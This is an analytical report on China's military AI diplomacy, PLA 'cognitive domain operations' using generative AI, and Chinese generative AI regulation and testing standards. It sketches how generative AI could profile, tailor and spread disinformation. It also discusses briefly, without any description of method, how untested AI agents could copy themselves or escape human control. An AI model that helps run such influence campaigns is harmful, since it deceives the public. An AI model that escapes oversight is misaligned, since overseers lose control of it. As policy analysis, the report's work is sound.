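China may be making these requests because it sincerely wants to reduce the risk of war. Chinese specialists have warned about escalation in journals written for their Chinese peers, where they had little reason to reassure foreigners. Chinese diplomats made the main requests under Biden and repeated them after Trump returned to office in 2025. China also reached an understanding with Biden on nuclear weapons in 2024 and kept talking to Trump's officials in 2026.

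Beijing continued those talks during a dispute over chips. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. Three days later, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety, according to Global Times. This is some evidence that he values the dialogue for its own sake, but he also had a reason to keep Trump friendly, since China wanted to prevent further export controls.

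In November 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi and his Dutch counterpart, Tom Berendsen, issued a joint statement supporting multilateral governance of military AI, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad, citing the South China Morning Post. They also agreed to keep talking about export controls. Beijing had a commercial reason for the meeting too, because the Dutch company ASML is a leading maker of chip-making equipment.

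On the other reading, China is trying to slow a stronger rival. A ban on seeking absolute advantage would affect the leader first, and Chinese diplomats often combine it with demands to lift technology controls that hold China back. Jiang's March statement criticized only the United States, while *PLA Daily* was urging Chinese troops to learn from the same American operations. China also declined the A Coruña principles, which would have applied to its own forces.

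Trump expressed a similar suspicion in September when he said "they want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot", according to CBS News. He did not make clear who "they" were, and his opinion is not evidence of Beijing's motives.

China's requests have been a poor way to hold the United States back, if that is their aim. They are unenforced, and Washington has refused both the A Coruña principles and negotiations on autonomous weapons. They may work better on other audiences. *Behind Beijng's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, published by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research center, interprets the 2021 paper as an attempt to present China as a responsible power. China could want that reputation whether or not it also feared an accidental war.

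The motives can also coexist. CNAS advises the United States to simultaneously constrain China's military AI, build up its own and negotiate with Beijing to reduce risks. Few people would conclude from this that its concern about war is insincere. Beijing has similar reasons to want both a safer competition and a slower American program.

The limits China would accept are a better guide to its priorities than its general statements. If the United States had 12 units of autonomous drones and China had 8, a cap of 8 would require the United States to give up 4 units and China none, while a cut of one quarter would require them to give up 3 and 2. If China supported only caps that left its own forces untouched, the case for the second reading would be stronger. If it accepted a cut, or a limit in an area where it was ahead, that would be good evidence that it wants to reduce risk.

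Smaller steps would also be informative. China could publish its rules for reviewing new autonomous weapons, as the A Coruña principles suggest, without asking for chips in return. It could also use the incident channel to report an accident of its own. After China's silence during the 2023 balloon incident, a prompt and embarrassing admission would be stronger evidence than another appeal for restraint.

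## Generated content as a weapon and a threat

China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' affairs. PLA writers, meanwhile, discuss using text, images and video to weaken an enemy's will to fight. They call this cognitive domain operations (认知域作战), which aim to change what people believe, feel and decide.

In an October 2022 *PLA Daily* article, Liu Shuguang described these operations as a contest over consciousness and thinking that continues in peace and war. In his account, one side selects and processes information to influence judgments, win people over and turn events in its favor. *中国人民解放軍が想定する認知域作戦の特徴* (Naganuma, 2025), a Japanese study of such articles, finds that the goal they describe is to make an opponent submit with little or no fighting.

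The term covers battlefield deception as well as propaganda, because the writers Naganuma collected want to influence perception, knowledge, psychology and decision-making. A fake radar picture, for instance, would attack perception, while threatening messages to soldiers' families would attack psychology.

Small Wars Journal's *Assessing “Cognitive Warfare”* (2025) credits the PLA with introducing cognitive warfare more than a decade ago, and finds no common understanding of it. But Naganuma traces the term "cognitive war" to US military writing of the late 1990s, and a 2003 *PLA Daily* article on the cognitive domain drew on American ideas about networked warfare. The term "cognitive domain operations" appeared in the newspaper around 2015, but China's 2019 defense white paper didn't mention them.

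*Cognitive Warfare* (Cheatham, Geyer and colleagues, 2025) quotes a prediction by He Fuchu, a vice president of the Academy of Military Science, that the human brain would become "a new combat space". Some PLA writers take this literally and discuss brain-computer interfaces and drugs that act on the nervous system. Others doubt that such methods will work soon. Content from generative AI can reach people through their phones, without access to the brain.

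### How generative AI would serve an influence operation

The 14 *PLA Daily* theory articles on this subject that Takagi found from 2023 describe similar methods, which resemble online advertising. A complete operation would have four steps:

1. **Profiling.** Software collects what people read, buy and post, and sorts them into groups. A language model can summarize each group's opinions and worries.
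2. **Tailoring.** The model writes different material for each group. The articles compare information to ammunition that has to match its target, and expect models such as ChatGPT to write disinformation.
3. **Spreading.** Operators post the material on social media. Some writers also want to manipulate recommendation algorithms so that deepfakes (realistic AI-made forgeries of people) appear on the target's devices.
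4. **Measuring.** Operators check whether people's beliefs or behavior changed, and revise the material.

Takagi's account omits the fourth step, and operators simply keep influencing the target. Unlike an advertiser, who can count sales, an army can't easily observe whether an enemy's will to fight has fallen.

In April 2024, the Ordnance Science and Research Academy, a defense research institute that is part of the Chinese state-owned arms maker Norinco, applied to patent a way of using Sora, OpenAI's video generator, for cognitive warfare. According to Haver, China granted the patent a year later.

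In *生成式人工智能对国际安全的影响*, the civilian scholars Jia and Wang (2025) acknowledge that the effect of messages written by people is hard to predict and to assess afterward. They expect generative AI to get around this through something like evolution. An attacker releases thousands of versions of a falsehood, most disappear, and the survivors suit audiences of different nationalities, classes and levels of education. Jia and Wang present this mainly as something the United States could do to China, but the method would work the same way for a Chinese attacker.

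The comparison with evolution has a weakness. If an attacker posts 1,000 versions and ten spread widely, the attacker learns only that people will share those ten. Some people may have shared them as jokes or to warn their friends. An attacker who copies the most popular versions will get better at attracting attention but may not change anyone's mind.

AI could help more with language. During a Chinese campaign against Taiwan in 2022, differences between mainland and Taiwanese usage revealed the origin of some of the material. Naganuma expects such operations to become considerably harder to counter if the PLA uses generative AI to overcome this problem.

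### Chinese fears of being a target

Chinese military writers also worry about fabricated intelligence. *PLA Daily* warned in June 2020 that rival intelligence agencies could use deepfakes to interfere with each other's work. In 2024, researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology wrote that deepfakes made it much harder to use the internet for intelligence, according to Haver.

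Generated text weakens one of an analyst's main safeguards, comparing sources. Ten websites that report the same missile test normally justify more confidence than one, but not if an adversary's model wrote all ten reports.

Chinese influence operations could even mislead Chinese analysts. Jia and Wang warn that AI tools trained on polluted online information, or using it, may repeat its errors. PLA intelligence tools collect material from foreign news sites and social media, where an influence operation would also publish. They could therefore collect falsehoods written for foreigners and present them to Chinese analysts as foreign opinion.

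False orders are a narrower danger. A 2021 *PLA Daily* article lists voices and handwriting among the things AI can forge, and soldiers use both to recognize their commander. *基于大模型的指挥信息系统多模态欺骗对抗架构* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design that uses models able to handle several kinds of media to counter deception in command information systems. A simpler precaution is to confirm an unusual order with a code or through a second channel, but civilians have no such channel for checking a video of a general.

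*Social media fake news detection model in the context of cognitive domain operations* (Zhang, Wei and Song, 2025) proposes software to detect disinformation aimed at the public. The software examines a news item together with the accounts that post it and the comments below it, which could reveal a coordinated campaign even when the text looks normal.

Political bias in foreign models is another worry. In June 2024, researchers at the People's Public Security University, which trains police, warned that careless use of ChatGPT could weaken the Party's ideological leadership of intelligence work. They noted that an American company had built it, largely from English text. They also listed "ideological neutrality" as a danger, so they evidently didn't want neutral analysis to replace the bias.

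Haver fears the opposite bias in models built to follow Party ideology. Haver adds that this bias could reinforce a reported tendency in China's intelligence services to assume the worst of foreigners, and so encourage overreaction in a crisis.

Jia and Wang cite a Chinese experiment that tested ChatGPT for pro-American bias. Its designers gave ChatGPT summaries of 173 US foreign policy actions from 1950 to 2024, including sanctions, vetoes and military interventions, and asked it to describe them and explain the motives. They compared the emotional tone of its answers with that of texts about the real events, and found that ChatGPT made American conduct look more justified. This is useful evidence of a difference in tone, but the result depends on the comparison texts. If those were unusually hostile to the United States, a neutral answer would also look pro-American.

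### What military writers and censors both assume

Military writers and civilian regulators both assume that generated content can endanger the state. Zhang and colleagues, in a command-and-control journal, warn that an enemy's fake news threatens social stability, which is also a main concern of content regulation. Military language has also influenced writing on online opinion. Jing, Xia and colleagues (2025), most of them police-university specialists in that field, call the cognitive domain a "key battlefield" in *以大概率思维应对小概率事件*.

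The two groups also meet at a senior level. Zhang Youxia, then a vice chairman of the CMC, attended a national conference on internet security in July 2023 with Minister of State Security Chen Yixin and the head of the CAC, according to Naganuma. That October, China's state broadcaster called for a stronger ability to win cognitive warfare, which Naganuma considers a rare public use of the term by a Party or government body. Censors and soldiers describe the danger in similar terms, though none of this proves that they follow a common plan.

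The shared assumption covers three different objects of concern.

| Object of concern | Example | Must the content be false? | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign disinformation | A foreign agency forges news of a defeat | It must be false or misleading | Tracing the source and publishing a correction |
| Domestic political speech | A Chinese user generates a satire of a leader | No; it may be opinion or fact | A correction can't refute an opinion, so censors remove it |
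| Leaked secrets | An officer pastes a deployment plan into a foreign chatbot | No; it does harm because it is true | Keeping secrets out of the tool in the first place |

Chen's September 2026 article on AI risks included foreign disinformation, leaked secrets and domestic speech. Most governments would recognize the first two as security problems. The case for restricting domestic speech depends on treating a threat to the Party's authority as a threat to the country.

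That case looks stronger if officials can attribute criticism to foreigners, because they can then treat domestic speech as foreign disinformation. A general reference to "hostile forces", like the one in Chen's article, makes that attribution easy. A stricter test would require evidence that a foreign government had produced or paid for the material.

### A fabricated retreat

During a war, an adversary could generate a video of a Chinese commander announcing a retreat and send it to the commander's troops. The video would be both foreign disinformation and a false order. The troops could protect themselves by checking with headquarters. Rules for Chinese AI companies would not stop an adversary that used its own model, though Chinese platforms could delete copies of the video.

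If a Chinese user made the same video as a joke, it would be domestic speech because no foreign government was involved, and the prohibited-content duties of Chinese AI services would become relevant. The joke could still cause harm if soldiers believed it. Whether it did would depend more on who saw it and when than on what the user intended.

The PLA might also make the video for an exercise, to test whether staff officers verify their orders. A visible "AI-generated" label would spoil the test, so only the exercise controllers should know the video is fake. If it leaked, the public could mistake it for a real announcement or an enemy forgery. It could also reveal secrets if it showed the unit's actual position or radio call signs.

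Software that correctly identified the video as AI-generated would produce the same result in all three cases. The detector proposed by Zhang and colleagues might distinguish a network of fake accounts from a single prankster, but it couldn't determine whether a commander had authorized an exercise. A forgery detector also wouldn't stop a leaked recording of a real retreat order, which could do more damage than any of the fakes.

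### Whether such operations work

The disinformation around US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 is a well-documented case of what PLA writers describe. Taiwan's defense ministry, whose figures Naganuma reproduces, counted 272 items from the Chinese side between 1 August and midday on 8 August.

| Aim of the items | Before China's military exercises | During the exercises | Total |
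|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest that China would take Taiwan by force | 13 | 78 | 91 |
| Damage the government's prestige | 12 | 39 | 51 |
| Disturb military and civilian morale | 6 | 124 | 130 |
| **Total** | **31** | **241** | **272** |

Items aimed at morale rose from 19 percent of the total before the exercises to 51 percent during them. One false report claimed that China was evacuating its citizens from Taiwan. A forged document purported to show that a Taiwanese body had paid American lobbyists to arrange Pelosi's visit. The PLA's Eastern Theater Command published a photograph of a Chinese sailor watching a Taiwanese frigate, and Taiwanese fact-checkers found signs of manipulation in the image.

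Naganuma concludes that cognitive domain operations had moved from theory into practice. The timing of the items and the command's own photograph support this conclusion, although most of the material came from anonymous accounts and the count came from the government under attack. The figures don't measure how many people believed the material. The campaign also took place nearly four months before ChatGPT's release, so the figures aren't evidence about ChatGPT or similar tools.

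Haver cites findings by OpenAI and Microsoft that covert Chinese influence networks have since used generative AI online. These findings don't establish that the PLA ran the networks or that the networks changed anyone's opinion. Norinco's Sora patent claims that generated content can effectively influence an enemy's decisions, but a patent is not evidence that it can.

Jia and Wang tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, by having it write ten short false reports about the discovery of alien life, with invented data, institutions and interviews, and then a news story summarizing them. The model added notices that the material was fictional, but an attacker could delete these. The test shows that one person can produce plausible falsehoods quickly. It doesn't measure whether readers would believe them, because Jia and Wang promised not to publish the reports and tested no readers. They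 also claim that some Western propaganda against China has become less effective over the past decade, but they give no measurement.

*中共「認知戰」的操作與影響*, a study in Taiwan's navy journal, examines public opinion more directly, using election polls and online debate from 2020 to 2023. It finds that both sides of the Taiwan Strait deliberately promoted narratives to influence the public. But polls alone can't isolate the effect of Chinese messages, because the economy, a scandal or the sight of Chinese warships may have changed people's views at the same time.

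A better test would randomly choose who sees a message and then compare the two groups:

effect = trust among people who saw it − trust among people who did not.

If 46 percent of the first group trusted their army and 50 percent of the second did, the message would have lowered trust by four percentage points. If it reached 5 percent of the population and had the same effect on them, national trust would fall by 0.2 percentage points. Random selection matters because people who seek out such messages may distrust the army already. A second survey some weeks later would show whether the effect lasted.

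Even a large effect on public opinion might have little military value, since people who distrust their army may still defend their country. A false order, by contrast, needs to deceive only one commander for perhaps an hour. An exercise could measure how often officers obey such orders without checking them.

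## Binding rules for generative AI services

Chinese regulators have little power over foreign forgers, but they can decide which chatbots and video generators Chinese companies may offer to the public, and on what conditions. Most of these conditions come from the Interim Measures, which have only 24 articles, and from standards that fill in the details.

### What makes a rule binding

Chinese AI rules take several legal forms. Ignoring one can cost a company its service, while ignoring another may cost it nothing.

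| Form | Example | What makes it binding in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Law, passed by the national legislature | Cybersecurity Law | Regulators and courts enforce it, and lower rules borrow its penalties |
| Departmental rule, issued by ministries and agencies | Interim Measures | The agencies can inspect companies and suspend services |
| Mandatory standard (GB) | GB 45438-2025, on labels for generated content | Companies must follow its technical instructions |
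| Recommended standard (GB/T) | GB/T 45654-2025, on the safety of generative AI services | Regulators can use it to judge a company's filing |
| Guidance framework | AI Safety Governance Framework | Nothing directly, though it can shape later standards |

Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance vendor, lists GB/T 45654-2025 as recommended and the labeling standard as mandatory. According to the translation in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), GB/T 45654-2025 supports filing, testing and evaluation. A company that used different tests would not break the law, but it would have to persuade the regulator that its tests were as good.

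Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, so some of the companies that take the tests also helped shape them. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the standard's stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### What the Interim Measures require

The purposes listed in Article 1 of the Interim Measures include the "healthy development and regulated use" of generative AI, national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens and organizations, as translated in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). Article 2 limits the rules to services for the public in mainland China. The law firm Han Kun (2023) points out that this excludes research and internal applications. Article 3 calls for "tolerant and cautious" management,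 graded by type of service.

Article 4 requires providers to uphold the Core Socialist Values, the Party's official list of national and personal virtues. It forbids content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent, obscene, or "fake and harmful". It also requires measures against discrimination and protects privacy, reputation and intellectual property.

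Some of these prohibitions are much easier to test than others. An engineer can check whether a model reveals a stranger's phone number. But whether an answer harms the nation's image depends on an official's judgment, so a cautious company will probably block some answers that the official would have allowed.

Articles 7 and 8 cover model training. Providers must use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and obtain consent to use personal information unless the law allows an exception. They must also take "effective measures" to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. If people label the data, providers must write clear labeling rules, train the labelers and spot-check their work.

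Under Article 9, a provider is responsible as a "producer" of online content, which makes it more like a newspaper than a website that only hosts what its users write. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities. If users break the law, the provider must act against them, for example by warning or suspending them, and report that too. Other articles require providers to keep users' conversations confidential, handle complaints and prevent children from becoming addicted to the service.

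Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which roughly means services that people could use to spread views or organize others. A public chatbot easily qualifies, but a tool that removes background noise from recordings might not. The CAC now runs a filing system for generative AI services as a whole and cites the Interim Measures as its basis.

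Article 19 lets inspectors require a provider to explain its training data and algorithms. Article 20 provides for technical measures, such as blocking, against foreign services that don't comply. Article 21 relies on the penalties in existing laws. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, criticize the provider publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

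### How promotion gained ground in 2023

The CAC published a draft in April 2023. The CAC and six other regulators issued the final text on 10 July, according to *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized* (Library of Congress, 2023). The six included the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy, and the ministries for science and industry. All three have reasons to want the AI industry to grow.

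The table compares the final text with AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023).

| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of products, and public services | Public services only |
| Output | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers take measures to improve accuracy |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure truth and accuracy | Providers take measures to improve them |
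| Security assessment | Every public service, before launch | Services that can influence opinion or mobilize people |
| Forbidden output | Prevent a repeat within three months, by retraining for example | Retrain, with no deadline |
| Separate fine | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |
| Support for industry | One short article | Adds shared computing power and public training data |

The change on accuracy mattered most. No developer can guarantee that everything a language model writes is true, so every public chatbot would eventually have broken the draft rules by stating something false. The final text instead requires companies to make an effort to ensure accuracy, which they can document.

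The final text was more lenient in some respects but stricter in others. It added a duty to report illegal content and users to the authorities, and a power to act against foreign services. It also added national security and the nation's image to the list of protected subjects, but dropped a vague ban on content that might upset the economic or social order.

The final rules dropped one of the draft's protections for users, a ban on companies building profiles of them from their conversations. They also dropped the draft's real-name rule, but this probably changed little, since the rule only repeated a requirement in the Cybersecurity Law. Overall, the drafters made concessions on cost and technical feasibility but few on political content.

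### How a company files a chatbot

Suppose a Hangzhou company has trained its own language model on Chinese and English text and wants to release a public chatbot. GB/T 45654-2025 sets the following targets for the company.

| Check | Minimum size | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | A random sample of unspecified size | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
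| Filtered training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Keyword list | 10,000 keywords | Update every week |
| Test questions | 2,000, with samples of 1,000 for people and 1,000 for software | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500, with a sample of 300 | Refuse at least 95% |
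| Questions the model should answer | 500, with a sample of 300 | Refuse at most 5% |

The company begins with its data sources, which can be websites, data suppliers or open datasets. If 60 of 1,000 pages sampled from a web forum contained forbidden material, a rate of 6 percent, the company could not collect data from the forum. It also has to filter everything it collects. The standard allows foreign data but requires a "reasonable" combination with domestic data, without giving a ratio.

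People then check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items. The data passes if no more than 160 are bad, which is 4 percent. Suppose 3.5 percent of the whole collection is bad. An average sample would contain 4,000 × 0.035 = 140 bad items, but the number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(4,000 × 0.035 × 0.965) ≈ 12.

If 3.5 percent of the collection were bad, an average sample would contain 140 bad items, below the limit of 160, and the company would pass about 96 percent of the time. If 4.5 percent were bad, the average would be 180, and the company would pass only about 7 percent of the time. The sample can therefore distinguish a slightly better collection from a slightly worse one even if the collection has a billion items, though 3.5 percent of a billion is still 35 million bad items.

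The company also compiles its keyword list. The standard requires at least 200 keywords for each of eight risks under the Core Socialist Values and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination, or 2,500 in total. The company can distribute the other 7,500 as it chooses.

The test questions cover 31 risks. Besides those 17, the risks include commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information. The 90 percent target applies to the model's original output, before any filter removes forbidden words. The finished chatbot may therefore do better than the test result suggests.

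The company cannot pass the refusal tests by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether, because the chatbot should answer some questions on subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. For example, it should explain how China chooses members of its legislature but refuse to write a leaflet calling for the Party's overthrow. It may refuse at most 15 of a sample of 300 questions it should answer, and answer at most 15 of a sample of 300 it should refuse.

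The company then applies through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). After completing the filing, it must prominently display the model's name and filing number, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). If its chatbot instead connected directly to another company's filed model, the company would only need to register with the local office. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* calls the system "a licencing regime", although "filing" sounds like a notification.

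### Labels, incidents and ethics reviews

Labeling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. Services must add a visible notice to generated content, such as a watermark reading "generated by AI", and a hidden label in the file's metadata. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a legal review of the year, reports that more than 30 companies in Shanghai have tested whether they can recognize one another's hidden labels. This should help platforms identify ordinary generated videos, but someone who wants to deceive people can crop out the watermark and strip the metadata.

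In September 2025, the CAC also issued rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents. Most network operators have four hours to report a fairly serious incident to the provincial office. That month, TC260 published a non-binding guide for generative AI. Its examples of fairly serious incidents include large data leaks and grave violations of the Core Socialist Values. Companies should report such incidents immediately if five occur within 24 hours, if they affect more than 10,000 users, or if they could have a bad effect on society.

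The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has a separate provision on AI. People's Daily's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* lists its main themes as support for basic research, better ethics rules, closer monitoring of risks and stronger safety oversight. These are mainly tasks for the state, so the provision gives regulators a firmer legal basis without specifying which tests companies must run.

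In March 2026, regulators issued measures on ethics reviews. Organizations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up committees, and some high-risk projects that affect people's behavior, emotions or health need an expert review, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. An August 2025 draft required expert reviews of research on highly autonomous decision systems and on systems that guide public opinion. Ethics reviews can therefore begin while a system is still in development, well before a filing.

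### Human-like chatbots

Since 15 July 2026, separate rules have covered AI services that imitate a human personality and provide sustained emotional interaction, such as virtual friends. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they do not offer such interaction, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency. Providers must remind users that they are talking to AI, and must show further reminders, such as pop-up messages, to users who seem addicted.

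The rules ban offering virtual partners or relatives to minors. CGTN Japanese's *中国で7月から未成年者への仮想パートナー提供などのサービスを厳禁へ* reports that children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other human-like services. A service must submit a security assessment if, for example, it has a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Southern Metropolis Daily.

Xinhua's summary also lists pleasing users excessively and manipulating their emotions to make them take unreasonable decisions among the banned activities. A month earlier, *PLA Daily* had warned commanders about similar sycophancy. However, the civilian ban applies to virtual companions, and a program that flatters a manager about a business plan would normally be exempt as a work assistant.

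### Drafts from late 2026 and the missing AI law

In October 2026, the Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover core technology for models that were trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters (internal numerical settings) or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance. Open-source technology that is already public would be exempt. A spokesperson said the aims included preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control, according to The Straits Times. The controls would also protect a Chinese commercial advantage.

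A November draft from the National Data Administration would let AI companies cite reasonable and necessary measures they took against forbidden output as grounds for reducing or removing their liability, etnet reports. This would soften the responsibility that Article 9 of the Interim Measures places on providers and give companies another reason to keep careful records of their tests.

China still had no general AI law in early November 2026, according to the Chinese business magazine Caixin. Official promises during the year varied in strength:

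- In March, the national legislature's standing committee promised only to strengthen "research" on AI legislation.
- In May, the State Council, China's cabinet, promised to accelerate comprehensive legislation. But National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) lists 14 bills that it planned to submit that year, and none is an AI law.
- On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC promised faster work on "basic, comprehensive" legislation, along with safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.

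The NDRC also plans transition periods and trial schemes for companies, and more openness about safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*. Cities and provinces have been drafting their own rules. The state magazine Liaowang describes this local work as exploratory steps toward national rules on AI safety.

The lack of a general law leaves gaps between rules written for particular services, but it also lets regulators act quickly. They published the rules on human-like chatbots in April and began applying them three months later.

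### Filings and enforcement

Providers had completed 988 filings by the end of June 2026, 1,112 by the end of August and 1,245 by the end of October. Registrations of applications that use filed models grew faster, from 598 to 955 over the same four months. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) cautions that these figures are not counts of models or companies. More than 700 million people in China were using generative AI by the end of June.

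The CAC's bimonthly notices do not include the number of refused or withdrawn applications, so the totals show that the system handles many services, but not how often it keeps an unsafe one off the market.

Enforcement figures are less complete. In 2025, the CAC ran a national campaign against the misuse of AI, which first targeted unfiled services, training data and missing labels, then rumors, pornography, impersonation and fake accounts. In Shanghai, platforms and AI companies had removed more than 820,000 items, penalized over 1,400 accounts and taken down more than 2,700 AI agents by June, according to Mondaq. Companies took most of these actions under official direction, so the figures don't show how many providers the regulators punished.

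According to Mondaq, administrative penalties have mainly concerned content and missing filings. In June 2025, Shanghai regulators summoned the company behind Zhumengdao, a chat app whose virtual characters had produced vulgar material. People's Daily reports that a Shanghai court sentenced two people to prison, one for four years and the other for 18 months, for developing an AI app that produced obscene content for profit, though both have appealed. In another case, police detained a man accused of using AI to invent a story that the Party had disciplined two officials.

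### Which risks the tests measure

The tests in GB/T 45654-2025 give much more weight to forbidden content than to other hazards.

| Hazard | Treatment in the standard |
|---|---|
| Content contrary to the Core Socialist Values | At least 400 test questions, plus keywords and refusal tests |
| Discrimination | At least 450 test questions, plus keywords and refusal tests |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers | At least 40 test questions |
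| Backdoors | Regular inspections, with no pass mark |
| Help with making weapons | No separate category, though bans on terrorism or harm to health may cover it |
| AI that resists or escapes human control | No test |

The 90 percent target applies to all the questions together, which can hide a serious weakness. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern one risk, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model could fail all 25 and still score 97.5 percent if it passed all the others.

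Random checks of training data also miss rare material. Suppose one item in 10,000 explains how to make a nerve agent, so a collection of a billion items contains 100,000 of them. A random sample of 4,000 items would have about a 67 percent chance (0.9999^4,000) of containing none. Even if reviewers found one, it would count as only one of the 160 bad items allowed.

A defender of the system could reply that content control builds capacity for wider safety rules. The CAC learns from filings who runs which service, and inspectors can ask how a model works. Companies have learned to test models before release and again after major updates. If Beijing wanted to know whether chatbots help people make pathogens, it could add a 32nd risk to the tests, with new questions. The system already covers more than censorship. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* notes that some risks in an earlier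 version of the tests, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data, are widely recognized abroad.

This argument is convincing for the legal powers and the administrative routine, but less so for the tests. A reviewer can judge a political answer by reading it, but to find out whether an AI agent would copy itself to another computer, testers would have to give it tools and a realistic task, then watch what it did over many steps. A 90 percent target would also be far too low, because a single escape could be serious.

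Whether a service must be filed also depends on its influence on the public, not on its model's capabilities, so a small companion app may have to file while a company could use a much more capable model internally without filing it. The export-control draft is closer to what a wider safety rule would need because it selects models partly by size and performance. But it would control transfers of technology abroad, and would not require companies to test a model for safety before using it in China.

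## Whether the rules reach the armed forces

The Interim Measures regulate one activity, offering generative AI to the public. Most military uses do not involve that, so they fall outside the Measures even though the PLA has no written exemption. The Measures do not cover a powerful model that a company keeps for its own staff or an army keeps for its officers.

### Article 2, paragraph by paragraph

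The first paragraph of Article 2 applies the measures to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. The second gives precedence to any separate state rules on news, publishing, film, television and art. The third excludes companies, schools, research institutes, industry associations, cultural bodies and "related professional bodies, etc." that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

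That list does not mention the armed forces. The omission probably makes no difference, because the Chinese text ends the list with "etc." (等) and the first paragraph already leaves out organizations without a public service. The measures could even cover part of the PLA. Article 22 counts any organization or individual that offers such a service as a provider, so a military newspaper that opened a chatbot to its readers would fit the definition.

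Enforcing the measures against that newspaper would be difficult. AGORA's translation lists seven issuers: the CAC, the NDRC, the broadcasting regulator, and the ministries responsible for education, science, industry and the police. All seven are civilian agencies outside the PLA's chain of command. Article 16 also assigns oversight to civilian departments.

The drafters also did not define "the public", which Gong (2023) raises as an open question in *What You Need to Know About China's New Generative AI Measures*. He adds that a company can be a provider even if it only lets other programs use its model through an interface (API). Clearly, a model is public if any paying customer can use it, and not if it is limited to 200 officers in one headquarters. A model open to all of the PLA's roughly two million members would have a larger audience than many commercial apps. But the law firm Han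 Kun reads the rules as excluding internal applications, which suggests that a model's status depends on who may use it rather than how many people do.

### A soldier, a contractor and a military academy

If a lieutenant uses a public chatbot on his phone to summarize a report on an exercise, the company behind the chatbot owes him the same duties it owes any other user, including confidentiality. None of those duties requires anyone to check the summary before he puts it into a plan.

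If someone pastes a secret report into a civilian company's chatbot, the damage begins immediately, because the company's computers now hold the report. The company's duty of confidentiality may limit how far the information spreads, but the rules against pasting it come from secrecy law. A handbook on the secrecy of military facilities, carried by Sun Yat-sen University, lists five statutes with relevant duties, including the National Defense Law and the Law on Guarding State Secrets.

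Some rules on generated content also bind the lieutenant personally. The Deep Synthesis Provisions, China's earlier rules on realistic synthetic media, forbid "any organization or individual" from using deep synthesis services to make or spread information that the law prohibits, and forbid users from producing fake news. If he used a public video generator to make a fake news report of his commander ordering a retreat, he could break the provisions even though he is a soldier.

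If a defense company trains a model for one PLA unit and installs it on a closed network, it isn't offering the model to the public, so the company doesn't have to file the model under the Interim Measures or test how often it refuses political questions. The labeling rules don't apply either. According to the translation in Sabio (2025), *Notice on Promulgation of the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated or Composed Content*, they cover only internet service providers that are already subject to the rules on algorithms, synthetic media or generative AI. The unit could therefore use the model to make an unlabeled video for a deception exercise.

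The company might also sell the same model to the public as an office assistant. The rules would cover that version but not an identical copy at the PLA unit, because the duties apply to the service rather than the model itself. The contractor would still have to obey general laws, such as those on personal information, and the terms of its contract. The PLA can write whatever tests it wants into that contract, but outsiders may never see them.

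Military academies can rely most directly on the third paragraph of Article 2, since it names education and research institutions. The researchers who adapted Meta's model to make ChatBIT did not need to make a filing because they did not offer the prototype to the public. In *PLA Watch #1*, Morris and Gao (2025) summarize a more ambitious design by researchers at the National University of Defense Technology and an army equipment office. The researchers want a large model to assess the battlefield in real time and help plan joint operations, and they say a central problem is the need for vast training datasets. Article 7 would require a public provider to take steps to make such data more accurate, but it does not require this of the university while the model stays in-house.

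Civilian regulation may still affect the models an academy uses. If the academy downloads a Chinese model whose developer also runs a public chatbot, the model may retain political training that the developer gave it to pass the CAC's tests. Those tests would not show whether the model is accurate about air defense. A model adapted from Llama would probably lack both the Chinese political training and the military knowledge.

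### Who makes law for the PLA

China's Legislation Law, which determines who may make which rules, gives the CMC the power to issue military regulations. The PLA's services and theater commands, along with the People's Armed Police, can issue lower-ranking military rules. Both kinds apply inside the armed forces. The CMC could therefore order every unit to test a language model before using it, but the CAC could not.

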